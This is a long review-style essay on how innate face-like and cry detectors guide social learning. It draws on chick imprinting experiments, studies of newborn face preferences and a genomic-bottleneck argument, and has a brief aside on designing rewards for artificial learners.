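# Innate face and infant-cry detectors and how they guide social learning in animals, people and machines

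## How built-in responses can attach to things a brain has not yet learned

Many animals respond to members of their own species, or conspecifics, before they have had a chance to learn about them. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) report in their review, *Face detection mechanisms*, that newborn babies, newly hatched chicks and tortoise hatchlings prefer patterns arranged like a face to other patterns. The usual explanation is that animals have a template, a built-in detector that responds to a simple pattern typical of conspecifics, such as two dark blobs above a third. An infant's cry may act on a similar detector for sound.

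An innate template can distinguish a face from a wall, but not a mother from an aunt. Face detection is a broad filter that quickly draws attention to anything with roughly the right layout. Telling individuals apart requires what Kobylkov and Vallortigara call face discrimination, which depends on learning the fine detail of particular faces. Yet the attachments that matter in an animal's life are mostly to particular individuals, whom it meets only after its genes are fixed. How an innate response becomes attached to those individuals is a puzzle, and crude detectors may be part of the answer.

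### Why genes cannot specify a mother

An animal's brain learns through experience to represent its mother with a particular pattern of activity, which has no label fixed in advance. Some of the clearest examples of learned representations come from people. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes what single neurons do while such patients look at pictures. Each patient saw about 100 pictures, six times each. One neuron in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fired for Prince William and for Kate Middleton. Another fired for the cricketer Alastair Cook, two months after a series in which he had been the outstanding player. That response must have been learned, because no gene specifies Cook. Earlier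 recordings from these "concept cells" showed that they respond to different photographs of the same person and also to the person's name, written or spoken.

*Adult-born granule cells modulate CA2 network activity during retrieval of developmental memories* (2024) reports that mouse pups can tell their own mother from an unfamiliar one within a week of birth, and that they need a part of the hippocampus called CA2 to do it. They can still tell the two apart as adults, after more than a month away from their mother, but they now spend more time investigating the stranger, whereas pups spend more time investigating their mother. Since the response changes while the animal still recognises its mother, the brain's representation of her is separable from the response, and something has to join them.

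The human genome is too small to list every connection in the cortex, so it must encode rules for wiring instead, including any wiring that joins a built-in response to things the brain has not yet learned. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, called this limit a "genomic bottleneck", and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimated its size. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full table of their connections takes about 90,000 bits, which fits easily in a genome that can hold some 200 million. The human genome holds around 10⁹ bits, but a list of the connections among the cortex's roughly 10¹⁰ neurons would need at least 10¹⁵, because each neuron has thousands of connections and identifying one neuron among 10¹⁰ takes about 33 bits.

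But rules can encode a surprising amount. Shuvaev and colleagues trained an artificial network with about 600,000 connections to read handwritten digits, and trained a second network, with only some 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate the first network's connections. The generated network read 94 per cent of digits correctly before any training of its own, against 98 per cent for a fully trained one. So the bottleneck does not rule out inborn recognition of something fairly intricate, if it looks the same in every generation. A mother's face differs from one generation to the next, so selection could not have fitted a template to it. Precise built-in knowledge can also slow learning when the world differs from what that knowledge was built for. When given pictures of clothing instead of digits, the pre-wired network learned somewhat more slowly than one that started from random connections.

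Genes can wire a detector to the eye or the ear because the nerve cells there sit in predictable places, but the cells that will store a given memory do not. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Excitability-Independent Memory Allocation for Repeated Event*, taught mice to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock to the feet. They first used a virus to put light-sensitive proteins into a random set of neurons in the lateral amygdala, where such fears are stored, so that one colour of light excited those neurons and another silenced them. If the experimenters excited the neurons just before training, silencing them the next day weakened the fear. Without the earlier excitation, silencing a similar random set had no effect. It seems the memory is stored in whichever cells are most excitable at the moment of learning. When the mice had the same training again a day later, they no longer needed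 the original cells to remember the tone. The experiment tested fear of a tone, not knowledge of a mother, but it is hard to see how genes could run a fixed connection to cells that are selected by chance and no longer needed after a second training session.

Direct wiring is more plausible for brain regions than for single cells, because regions turn up in predictable places. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, note that the patch of human cortex that responds to faces lies in much the same spot from one person to the next. A fixed connection from that patch might signal that a face is present, but not that the face is one's mother's. People blind from birth also come to love their families without ever seeing a face. Direct wiring therefore doesn't explain how built-in responses attach to things the brain has to learn, which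 Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, treats as a "symbol grounding problem".

### Three jobs for a crude detector

The template can guide learning about the mother without identifying her, as long as it is active more often when she is present than when she is absent. Its output can then act on systems that do learn. How it acts on them depends on the kind of signal, and two kinds need explaining.

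A teaching signal specifies what a learning system's output should have been. If a network has outputs y₁ to yₙ and the right answers were t₁ to tₙ, the teaching signal is the set of differences tᵢ − yᵢ, and each difference gives the direction in which to correct one output. A reward is a single number that measures how well things went. The learner has to try variations to find out what would have gone better, which is why Marblestone and colleagues call learning from reward generally much less efficient than learning from a teaching signal. An innate reward is fixed before learning, so some outcomes are worth seeking or avoiding from the start. Sweetness and pain are familiar examples.

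A crude detector could do any of three jobs. The first is to direct attention. A baby that keeps turning towards faces sees a lot of them, so a learning system that only picks up regularities in what it sees will learn a good deal about faces, even without a signal marking them as important.

The detector could also label moments for a second system to learn from. Its output would serve as a teaching signal, marking whatever is present at that moment as a positive example. The second system would then learn what the labelled moments have in common, which may include the mother's voice, smell or way of moving, none of which is in the detector's template.

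An innate detector could also deliver reward or distress. An animal that finds the presence of another member of its species rewarding will seek it out, and one that finds an infant's cry unpleasant has a reason to stop hearing it, whether by feeding the infant or walking away.

Marblestone and colleagues give a similar list. They suggest that the brain could use innate detectors to bias what reaches a learning network, to train simple classifiers directly, or to supply local reinforcement signals. The reinforcement they describe, however, makes one patch of network better at picking out a feature such as a hand or a face. An animal could become very good at recognising faces this way and still have no desire for company.

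That gap is easy to overlook because the most common experiment in this field measures where a young animal looks or goes. Looking at a face does not show that a baby values it, since people also stare at things they dislike, such as road accidents. Nor does looking show that the detector labels anything for a second system. *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* (Wang, Vasas and colleagues, 2024) treated it as an open question whether young animals' inborn preferences influence their learning at all, and tested this with coloured discs. In their first two hours of sight, chicks preferred a red disc to a yellow one, scoring 0.65, where 0.5 means no preference. Other chicks lived for a day with a disc of one colour so that they would imprint on it. Imprinting is the rapid early learning by which a young animal becomes attached to what it has been exposed to. The red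 and yellow groups had the same exposure and showed about the same interest in their discs during it. Afterwards, the red group clearly preferred its own disc to orange and yellow ones, while the yellow group hardly distinguished its disc from most of the alternatives.

Since exposure and interest were equal, attention alone does not easily explain the difference, and the inborn preference seems to have affected learning in some other way. The experiment used discs rather than members of the animal's own species, but its design shows how to test for more than orienting, which means turning the eyes, head or body towards something. An experimenter can show that a detector aims attention by finding that an inexperienced animal orients towards the right pattern. Showing that the detector labels moments requires holding exposure constant and finding that learning still depends on whether the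 detector was active. Showing that it produces reward or distress requires finding that the animal does more to obtain or escape the stimulus than curiosity would explain, such as working or giving up something else. A detector that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

### False alarms and misses

A crude detector makes two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a response when no conspecific is there, as when someone sees a face in the Moon or in a cloud. A miss is a failure to respond when a conspecific is there. For example, when a mother leans over the cot from behind her baby's head, the baby sees her eyes below her mouth, and her face no longer fits the template. A looser template reduces misses but increases false alarms, because it matches more odd views of the mother and also more clouds.

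The harm from a false alarm depends on what the detector does. If it only directs attention, the animal briefly looks at the wrong thing. If it delivers reward, the animal is rewarded for staying near the wrong thing, which is sometimes dangerous. McCabe (2026) notes in *Filial Imprinting*, a review of chick research, that inexperienced chicks will approach a stuffed polecat, a predator.

Marblestone and colleagues argue that a system trained by a crude detector can become better than the detector, because it can rely on different cues and because several imperfect sources of evidence can correct one another. Suppose that a template is active on 100 occasions, 80 with the mother present and 20 triggered by various lamps, curtains and cushions. The mother's voice and smell recur across the 80, while the false alarms have almost nothing in common, so a learner that looks for what the labelled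 occasions share will learn to recognise the mother. It can then recognise her in the dark or upside down, where the template misses her. The argument depends on the false alarms having different causes. If the same teddy bear caused all 20, the learner would learn to recognise the bear as well.

### What counts as innate

Scientists use the word "innate" for several properties at once. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, lists among them that a trait is unlearned, that it develops in the same way despite changes in the surroundings, that the genes code for it, and that it is an adaptation, a product of natural selection. He argues that human psychological traits so often have some of these properties without the others that nobody can safely infer one from another. Many human adaptations, for example, depend heavily on learning. The properties do not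 always occur together outside psychology either. Normal human skin is universal, yet it needs vitamin C from the diet. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz answered such criticism by saying that what matters is the source of the information that fits a trait to its surroundings, and that for innate traits this source is the genes. Shea replies that much of what fits people to their surroundings comes from culture rather than from the genes or the individual's own learning.

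For detectors, a narrower sense of "innate" is enough. A response is innate if it is present without experience of the thing detected, even if it depends on other experience. McCabe describes how a chick's unlearned preference for a model fowl does not appear if the chick just sits quietly in a dark incubator, but the mild stress of being picked up and put in a running wheel is enough to bring it out. The preference still counts as innate because the handling, though necessary, gives the chick no information about what a hen looks like.

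Mallard ducklings are a less clear case. They prefer the call a mother of their species uses to gather her brood, even if they hatch from eggs kept in isolation. For a long time, that would have been enough to call the preference innate. But ducklings vocalise inside the egg, and Grossi, Duchesne and Maney (2026), in *Developmental and dynamic systems*, report that when Gottlieb prevented this, the preference vanished. Silenced ducklings that heard a chicken's call before hatching later preferred the chicken's call. Grossi and colleagues take the experiment as evidence against dividing behaviour into innate and learned at all. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, think it reveals a hearing system tuned so that the little an embryo hears is sufficient. Both readings fit the facts. Whether the preference is innate in the narrow sense depends on whether the ducklings are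 detecting a mother's call, which they had never heard, or a duck's call, which they had heard in the egg.

Sight is easier to control, because an embryo in a dark egg cannot see its own face. So much of the evidence comes from chicks mainly because experimenters can keep them in darkness until the test, as *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023) points out. They cannot do this with babies, who learn sounds in the womb and see people almost as soon as they are born. Depriving other mammals of visual experience, where it is possible, may itself cause damage. Versace and Vallortigara mention that rodents raised in the dark do not develop a normal visual cortex. An animal that shows no interest in faces after months without them may therefore have had a template and lost the use of it.

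The designers of an artificial learner know what it has before experience, because they put it there. The puzzle about animals still applies, though, because the designers fix the reward before training, when the network has no representation of a person for the reward to refer to and nobody knows where in the network one will form. If a crude detector and ordinary learning can tie an animal's concern to its mother, a similar arrangement might give a machine rewards that are about people, not just about whatever triggers the detector.

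## Newly hatched chicks and the mother hen

Domestic chicks can walk soon after hatching, and a chick that has a mother follows her. A chick with neither mother nor siblings will follow almost anything conspicuous. Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, describes how such a chick tries to snuggle up to the object, twittering softly, and calls shrilly when someone takes it away. After enough time with one object, the chick stays close to it and avoids new objects. Bolhuis defines imprinting as this narrowing of preference, not the following itself.

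Experimenters usually hatch chicks in the dark, show them an object for an hour or two when the chicks are about a day old, and return them to the dark. Later they let each chick choose between that object and another, and measure what share of its approach is toward each. Rotating red boxes and blue balls work well as objects for chicks to learn. Size matters a little. Ducklings in one experiment followed objects bigger than a matchbox and pecked at smaller ones. A stuffed hen has no advantage, and if anything, chicks need longer with it than with a box to form an equally strong preference.

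Yet chicks in a farmyard attach to the hen. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues found that chicks have some help in choosing her, and that this help comes from a different part of the brain from the one that does the learning. Work with simulated chicks examines whether they need it, since the hen may simply be the most conspicuous thing moving near the nest.

### Separating the memory from the predisposition

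Horn's group had already traced imprinting to a small region of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). When the experimenters destroyed the IMM before training, chicks formed no significant preference for the training object. When they destroyed it shortly after training, chicks mostly lost the preference. Damage to two other forebrain areas had no such effect. Chicks without an IMM could still learn to choose between two visual patterns to get a blast of warm air, so the operation had not left them blind or unable to learn.

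In 1984 Horn and McCabe reviewed several of these experiments and noticed that the effect of the damage depended on the training object. The damage severely reduced the preference of chicks trained on a red box, but only mildly reduced that of chicks trained on a stuffed hen (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014, *The two-process theory of face processing*). The hen-trained chicks seemed to have a second reason for approaching the hen, one that did not depend on the IMM.

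Chemical treatments also affected the two groups differently. DSP4, a toxin that depletes the signalling chemical noradrenaline in the forebrain, greatly weakened the preference of box-trained chicks but barely affected that of hen-trained ones. Bolhuis and colleagues found that testosterone injected shortly after hatching strengthened the preferences of chicks trained on the stuffed hen, but not of those trained on the box. Among untreated hen-trained chicks, those with more testosterone in their blood preferred the hen more strongly, while in box-trained chicks the hormone level was unrelated to preference. But Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, list a later experiment in which DSP4 delayed the period during which chicks develop their unlearned preference for the hen, so the toxin affects both systems.

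If hen-trained chicks without an IMM were relying on an unlearned preference for hens in general, they should fail to recognise the familiar one when both choices are hens. Johnson and Horn tested this by training chicks on one of two stuffed junglefowl and offering them both two hours later. Intact chicks preferred the one they had been trained on, but chicks without an IMM showed no significant preference, because both birds matched their predisposition equally well.

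Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn measured both influences in one experiment. They exposed day-old chicks to a rotating stuffed fowl, a rotating red box or plain white light, then gave them a choice between the fowl and the box either 2 or 24 hours later. By the later test, all the groups had shifted towards the fowl, even the one trained on the box. The gap between each trained group and the untrained group, which measures what the chicks had learned, stayed the same. The predisposition therefore added to the learned preference without erasing it. In dark-reared chicks, time in a running wheel brings out the predisposition only between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching.

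The brain also stores the memory outside the IMM. According to *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* (2019), a second store, whose location was still unknown, begins to work four to six hours after training and by 26 hours can support recognition without the IMM. This makes the anatomy of the learning system more complicated, but the system is still separate from the predisposition, which develops normally in chicks that never had a working IMM. McCabe's 2026 review still treats the IMM as a site where the brain stores the memory of the imprinting object.

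### What attracts an inexperienced chick

In experiments published in 1988, Johnson and Horn tested which features of the stuffed hen attracted chicks. They reared chicks in the dark, put them in running wheels for two hours at about a day old, and 2 or 24 hours later gave them a choice between an intact stuffed junglefowl and an altered one. Some altered versions had the wings, head, rump and legs reattached in the wrong places. For the most extreme version, they cut the pelt into small pieces and stuck these onto a rotating box. At 24 hours, the chicks preferred the intact hen only when the alternative had no recognisable junglefowl features. A hen with its parts in the wrong places attracted them as much as an intact one, and so did a head and neck mounted alone on a box.

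The predisposition therefore depends on something about the head and neck, but the head need not be a hen's. The chicks did not prefer the junglefowl to a stuffed duck (a gadwall) or to the stuffed polecat, and Bolhuis concludes that the predisposition is not specific to birds. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara, 2019) confirmed the preference for heads but found that other factors can limit how far it extends across species.

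Johnson and colleagues say the chicks respond to the correct arrangement of features in the head. The 1988 tests alone cannot establish this. Rosa Salva and colleagues note that the scraps on the box came from the hen's trunk, so the box had no eyes or beak in any arrangement, and a loose pair of eyes might have attracted the chicks just as well.

Drawings provide better evidence that the arrangement of features matters. In *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks*, Rosa Salva and Vallortigara (2010) tested two-day-old chicks that had never seen the inside features of a face. The chicks preferred to approach a face-like pattern even when the alternative had just as many features in its upper half, so a general liking for top-heavy patterns does not explain the result. The eye region was crucial, and shifting the eyes to one side also removed the preference.

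In 2011 Rosa Salva and colleagues put chicks in a runway with a human face at one end and visual noise at the other. The noise had the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the face. The chicks went to the face and stayed near it. A chick gains nothing from recognising human faces, so this preference seems to be a false alarm from a detector broad enough to respond to any face.

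### Face-selective neurons in chicks that have never seen a face

Chicks' behaviour shows that they distinguish face-like patterns, but not how their brains do so. In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) recorded from single neurons in six chicks aged 8 to 12 days. The chicks lived alone in cages with non-reflective walls, and everyone who fed or handled them wore a full-face mask painted black. Unlike the dark-reared birds in earlier work, these chicks had plenty of visual experience, but none of faces.

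The chicks watched a screen on which dark spots appeared for half a second inside the outline of a head. In the face-like pattern, two spots stood for eyes and one below for a beak. The other patterns included the face upside down, three spots in a line, the eyes alone and each spot alone. Of 540 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, a forebrain area involved in sorting objects into categories, 43 responded differently to the upright face than to any other pattern. Most of these responded at least twice as strongly to the face as to the average of the other patterns, though four fired least for the face. When the experimenters shifted the eyes to one side, the response shrank.

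The same analysis run on shuffled data produced about 20 face-selective neurons by chance. Kobylkov and colleagues can therefore be confident that their 43 include some real ones, but nearly half may be chance results. Another 39 neurons preferred the beak alone, so the area isn't devoted to whole faces. A second analysis is more reassuring. A computer program used the activity of all the recorded neurons to identify which of 11 images a chick was seeing. It identified the upright face 24 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by guessing. Using only the face-selective neurons, it reached 42 per cent, but that figure is inflated because the experimenters had picked those neurons for their response to faces.

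The face detector itself may lie earlier in the visual pathway than these neurons. About a third of them had their longest face-selective response after the picture disappeared, which suggests later processing. The area also receives much of its visual input through the optic tectum, the midbrain structure where Johnson and colleagues think the predisposition arises. Nobody had recorded from the tectum of a face-naive chick, and Kobylkov and colleagues leave the function of their neurons open. Still, upright and inverted patterns contain the same spots and the same amount of light, so these cells must be sensitive to the arrangement, and the chicks had never seen a face from which to learn it.

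### Movement that looks alive

Chicks also prefer some kinds of movement before they have seen an animal move. Experimenters test this with point-light displays, which show only a few dots marking the joints of a walking animal. Rosa Salva and colleagues report that inexperienced chicks prefer a point-light hen to dots that move in a non-biological way, but like a point-light cat just as much as the hen. Chicks also prefer objects that appear to move by themselves. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024) lists this kind of motion, the colour red and face-like patterns as guides to a suitable companion. *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2024) reports that chicks are also sensitive to whether moving figures face each other.

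These preferences partly compensate for one another's false alarms. A red box has no face, and a knot in the wood with two dark spots above a third resembles a face but does not walk. A cat has a face and walks, so the combination is better at detecting animals than at distinguishing safe ones from dangerous ones. This is usually good enough in the nest, where the hen is close by.

The preferences may share some of their development. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing in animal models*, review experiments in which chicks exposed to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, were worse at orienting to a stuffed hen, lifelike movement and face-like patterns. Lemche (2020), in *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress*, writes that the thyroid hormone that sets the timing of the sensitive period for imprinting also prepares chicks to learn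 about biological motion.

### A filter or a turn of the head

The predisposition could guide the learning system in two main ways. It could let only hen-like information into memory. Or it could just make the chick turn towards hens and approach them, and the learning system would then store whatever was in front of the chick.

In 1989, Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn tested whether the predisposition acts as a filter that limits learning to objects with a head. They let dark-reared chicks develop the preference for the stuffed fowl, which took until the chicks were about 50 hours old, and then trained them on the red box. The chicks still learned the box's characteristics, which such a filter should have prevented.

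That rules out a strict filter. Chicks also imprint more slowly on a stuffed hen than on a box, whereas a weaker filter that only made hens easier to remember should make them imprint faster. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a hen is more complicated to look at, but it gives the weaker filter no support. Johnson and colleagues favour the simpler account, in which the predisposition only affects which way the chick turns. The hen is nearby in the first days, and little else there has a head, so a chick that keeps turning towards heads will mostly learn about its mother. Johnson and Morton later used this account as the model for a theory of how babies come to recognise faces.

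Colour may work differently. Horn and Bolhuis suggested that preferences for simple features such as colour act as a coarse filter on memory. In one experiment, chicks exposed to a red object learned more about its shape than chicks exposed to a yellow object of the same shape. The experimenters attributed this to chicks paying more attention to red things. Wang and colleagues' experiment with red and yellow discs makes that explanation harder to accept, because their chicks showed about the same interest in both colours and still learned differently. The best evidence that an inborn preference affects learning beyond attention therefore concerns colour, and it does not apply to the head-and-neck predisposition.

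The predisposition keeps working after the first attachment, so it can redirect chicks that have attached to the wrong object. Bolhuis and Trooster trained chicks on either a red box or a stuffed hen, then exposed them to the other the next day. Chicks that began with the box shifted towards the hen, even when they had at first preferred the box more strongly than the other group preferred the hen. Chicks that began with the hen hardly changed their preference. In another experiment, attachment to a live hen was even stronger. After two days with her, chicks did not form an attachment to a moving cup, whereas chicks that had started with a toy windmill did.

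This protection does not extend to a particular mother. When Kent kept chicks with one live hen for three days and then with another for three days, they came to prefer the second. Chicks lost their preference for a familiar hen after four hours away from her. The predisposition can bring a chick back from a box to a hen, but the chick stays with its own mother only through learning and continued contact.

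### Where the value comes from

A chick looks at the object it has imprinted on, stays close to it, and protests when separated from it. The object gives the chick neither food nor warmth, so the value the chick places on it must come from something else.

Part of the answer is that seeing the object is itself a reward. Bolhuis cites experiments in which young birds learned a task when the only reward was the appearance of a conspicuous object. But the head-and-neck predisposition cannot be the only source of this reward, because chicks also imprint on boxes and cylinders, which have no head.

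The reward does not seem to come from recognition either. Johnson and Horn found that chicks without an IMM learned normally when their reward was seeing the imprinting object, although the same damage severely impaired their imprinting. So a chick can want to see the object without being able to form a lasting preference for it over others. Whatever supplies the reward is outside the IMM and is not very selective.

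Movement is one candidate for the innate reward. Hoffman and his colleagues proposed that young birds find movement innately rewarding, and that a moving object's colour and shape acquire value by occurring together with its movement. Their ducklings at first gave distress calls in front of a stationary object but were quiet while it moved. After they had spent time with the moving object, it calmed them even when it stood still. If Hoffman was right, an innate reward gave value to a colour and shape that the ducklings' genes could not have specified.

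Other results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Chicks can imprint on objects that never move, and several effects that conditioning theory predicts have not appeared. A possible exception is blocking, in which an animal that already expects a reward from one cue learns little about a second cue added to it. De Vos and Bolhuis kept chicks for six days with either two red cylinders or two yellow ones, then gave all of them a yellow and a blue cylinder together for a week. The chicks raised with yellow cylinders became less attached to the blue one than the chicks raised with red ones did. This fits blocking, but they may simply have stayed beside the yellow cylinder they were already attached to and ignored the blue one. Bolhuis thought it remained unclear whether imprinting links the memory of an object to something rewarding about it.

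Chicks can remember an object after their attachment has shifted to another. Bolhuis and Bateson gave chicks three days with one object and then three with a very different one, and the chicks came to prefer the second. After three more days with both, a preference for the first returned, so they had not forgotten it. Bateson's explanation is that one system recognises objects and a second, with limited capacity, controls behaviour. In his account, exposure to an object builds links between the two systems, which leaves less capacity for linking a new object. The links weaken with disuse, but the memory survives and can come to control behaviour again.

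An object can also gain social and sexual value for a chick at different ages. Vidal exposed male chicks to an artificial object during their first, second or third fortnight and tested them as adults. The two earlier groups became strongly attached to the object as chicks but did not prefer it as a sexual partner at five months. The latest group formed no significant attachment as chicks but strongly preferred the object as a sexual partner in adulthood. Recognising an object is evidently not enough to make it attractive in every way.

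A naive chick may still find the sight of a hen more rewarding than that of other equally conspicuous objects. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, found that a stuffed hen activated this part of the amygdala in visually inexperienced chicks more than a scrambled hen did. The amygdala has a role in emotion and social behaviour, so it could plausibly link detecting a hen to wanting to be near her, but activity there does not show that the chick finds the sight rewarding. A more direct test would be whether inexperienced chicks work harder for a glimpse of a hen than for a glimpse of an equally conspicuous box.

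## Newborn babies and face-like patterns

A newborn baby can turn its eyes and head towards what it likes, though it cannot walk up to it as a chick can. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) used this to test 40 babies, whose median age was nine minutes, by moving head-shaped pictures slowly past each one. The babies responded more to a drawing of a face than to either of two drawings with the same features scrambled, or to a blank outline.

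Few psychologists took much notice of the evidence that newborns prefer face-like patterns. Other experiments, which Morton and Johnson (1991) review in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, had found that one-month-olds look equally long at intact and scrambled faces, while two-month-olds look longer at the intact ones. Those results made sense if babies gradually learn what faces look like, but gradual learning would not explain a preference that is present at birth, gone at one month and back at two.

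### How the tracking test works

In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) repeated the experiment to check the newborn result, using 24 babies who were on average 37 minutes old. Each baby lay on its back in an experimenter's lap, its head lined up with the zero mark of a large protractor. The experimenter held a picture about 20 centimetres from the baby's face, waited for the baby to look at it, and moved it sideways at about five degrees a second. She had shuffled the pictures and could see only their identical backs, so she could not favour any of them. Two observers who did not know the purpose of the experiment then worked out from a video how far the baby had turned.

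On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, a scrambled face for 40 and a blank outline for 21. Most of the difference between the face and the blank outline therefore came from having features at all, and arranging them correctly added the other eight degrees.

A second experiment, in a different hospital, tested 41 babies on four pictures. Their eyes followed a drawn face further than a face with its features in the wrong places, and further than three dark squares arranged like an upside-down face. The result for the same squares the right way up did not differ significantly from the result for either the drawn face or the upside-down squares, so it remains unclear whether the bare three-blob pattern is enough.

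Other laboratories have had mixed success replicating the effect. Maurer and Young found it in eye movements but not head turns, and only when they scrambled the features severely. Easterbrook and colleagues failed to replicate it in 1999, as Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) note in *Newborns' Preference for Faces*.

### Why still pictures missed the effect

In the usual test for older babies, the experimenter shows one still picture straight ahead, removes it when the baby looks away, and records how long the baby looked. When Johnson's group used this method, 14 five-week-olds showed no preference among a face and three altered versions of it, while 15 ten-week-olds preferred the face. At 19 weeks, 12 of 15 babies looked at the face least, perhaps because a still drawing of a face had become dull. Making the features move brought the preference back.

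The group then showed the same four pictures to babies of the same three ages, who sat in a slowly rotating chair and had to keep turning to see the picture. This time the 38 five-week-olds followed the face furthest, and the older babies showed no preference. Even in the youngest group, only babies under about a month old preferred the face to any of the altered versions. The rotating chair therefore revealed a preference only in the youngest babies, and the still picture only in older ones. A difference in sensitivity between the tests would not explain this, because the more sensitive test should have been better at detecting a preference at every age. Morton and Johnson inferred that two separate mechanisms are at work.

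The important difference between the tests is probably where the picture appears, not whether it moves. Newborns cannot follow a moving object smoothly. They hold their gaze until the object is about ten degrees to one side, then their eyes jump to it. The tracking test therefore repeatedly measures whether something at the edge of a baby's vision draws its eyes, which a test with a single picture straight ahead never measures. Still pictures can reveal the preference if they are far enough apart. Kleiner found it in 1987 with pairs about 50 degrees apart, whereas an earlier experiment with pairs 30 degrees apart had not.

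### Blurred vision

Morton and Johnson concluded that babies are born with a template for faces, which they named Conspec. They thought three dark blobs, or even two circles side by side, might be enough to match it.

Newborns see poorly, so they may also look at a drawing of a face just because it is easy for them to see, not because it is a face. In the linear systems model, a precise version of this idea, a picture is a sum of light and dark waves, some coarse and some fine. The strength of each wave is its amplitude, and its position is its phase. A newborn sees almost nothing finer than two waves per degree of its field of view, and sees best between 0.2 and 0.5 waves per degree. According to the model, the baby should look at the picture with the most contrast in the range it can see. Phase, which determines how the parts of a picture are arranged, should make no difference.

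Kleiner tested the model on 48 babies less than two days old on average. She separated a drawn face and a lattice pattern into their amplitudes and phases, then swapped these to make two hybrids. Babies preferred the hybrid with the face's amplitudes to the one with the face's phases, as the model predicts. But when they had to choose between the face and the hybrid with the same amplitudes, they spent 69 per cent of the time looking at the face, rather than the 50 per cent the model predicts. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence for a template, although Kleiner did not.

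Visibility also matters. Newborns oriented far more to a checkerboard designed to suit their vision than to the drawn face. In *Face Perception During Early Infancy*, Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues (1999) used one standard method to test slightly modified versions of several of the earlier picture pairs. They found that newborns' preferences depended both on how visible a picture was and on how much it resembled a face.

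### Top-heavy patterns

Turati and colleagues also pointed out that Kleiner's face had more features in its upper half than in its lower half, while the lattice was nearly symmetrical. In most comparisons between a face and an upside-down face, the upright face is likewise more top-heavy. Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati, Viola Macchi Cassia and their colleagues had already found that babies one to four days old prefer top-heavy patterns of five squares that look nothing like a face. So the newborns in the earlier experiments may have liked top-heavy patterns in general.

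Turati and colleagues tested this by showing each baby two pictures, each with three black squares in a white head-shaped outline. In the first experiment, neither picture resembled a face, because the squares were off to one side. Sixteen babies looked for an average of 54 seconds at the version with two squares at the top and 38 seconds at the version with two at the bottom. In the second, 15 babies chose between a face-like pattern and the lopsided top-heavy one. They looked at the face-like pattern for 41 seconds and the other for 35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The third experiment tested the two explanations against each other. One picture had a face-like triangle of squares in the lower half of the head, and the other had an upside-down triangle in the upper half. Babies looked at the face-like triangle for 23 seconds and the upside-down one for 44.

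The first experiment shows that a pattern can attract newborns without being a face. The other two are weaker evidence against a template. The second tested only 15 babies, too few to rule out a modest preference for faces, and 11 of them did look more often at the face-like pattern. The picture in the third had eyes below the middle of the head, unlike a real face, so a template that included the head's outline might not match it well. A later result with photographs is harder to explain with a template. In their review *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, Simion and Di Giorgio (2015) report that newborns preferred a scrambled face with more features in its upper half to an intact one. Newborns also prefer patterns the review calls congruent, which have more features at the wider end of the outline, as a face does.

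Newborns' preference for upright face-like patterns depends on contrast as well as the position of the features. In 2005 Farroni and colleagues found that newborns preferred upright patterns to inverted ones when the features were dark on a light head, but not when they were light on a dark head. A preference for more features at the top cannot alone explain this difference, because reversing the contrast does not move the features. Farroni and colleagues suggested that newborn vision has evolved to suit faces lit from above, which have shadows around the eyes and mouth.

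Simion and Di Giorgio object that the absence of a preference proves little. Babies may find a reversed picture harder to see as an object against a background, in which case they might lose other preferences too. Experiments with adults give Farroni and colleagues some support. In *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences*, experimenters temporarily suppressed pictures from awareness. Upright faces reached awareness sooner than inverted ones, and this advantage was smaller when only the eye region kept its normal contrast.

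In 2019, Buiatti and colleagues recorded newborns' brain activity and found stronger responses to face-like patterns than to top-heavy patterns that did not resemble faces. This is evidence that top-heaviness alone does not explain newborns' response to faces, although a stronger brain response does not show that a baby would also choose to look at the face-like pattern.

The detector is not specific to human faces. Newborns showed no preference for a human face over a monkey's when experimenters matched the two for contrast and detail.

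### Overlap between the two eyes' images

Wilkinson and colleagues proposed in 2014 that newborns look at whatever gives their two eyes the most similar images. If two dark spots, such as another person's eyes, are roughly as far apart as the baby's own eyes, each eye can point at one of them and the images largely coincide. The same rule would explain why newborns prefer horizontal stripes to vertical ones, since horizontal stripes look the same when they shift sideways. When the researchers programmed the rule into a humanoid robot and showed it face-like patterns from earlier experiments, its preferences were like those of newborns.

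The model did not reproduce newborns' preference for upright faces over inverted ones, because turning a face upside down leaves its eyes the same distance apart. In *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, Reynolds and Roth (2018) still consider it the strongest model of newborn preferences, partly because it makes testable predictions. They suggest that adding a bias towards the upper visual field would improve it. But that bias, not the overlap between the eyes, would then distinguish an upright face from an inverted one.

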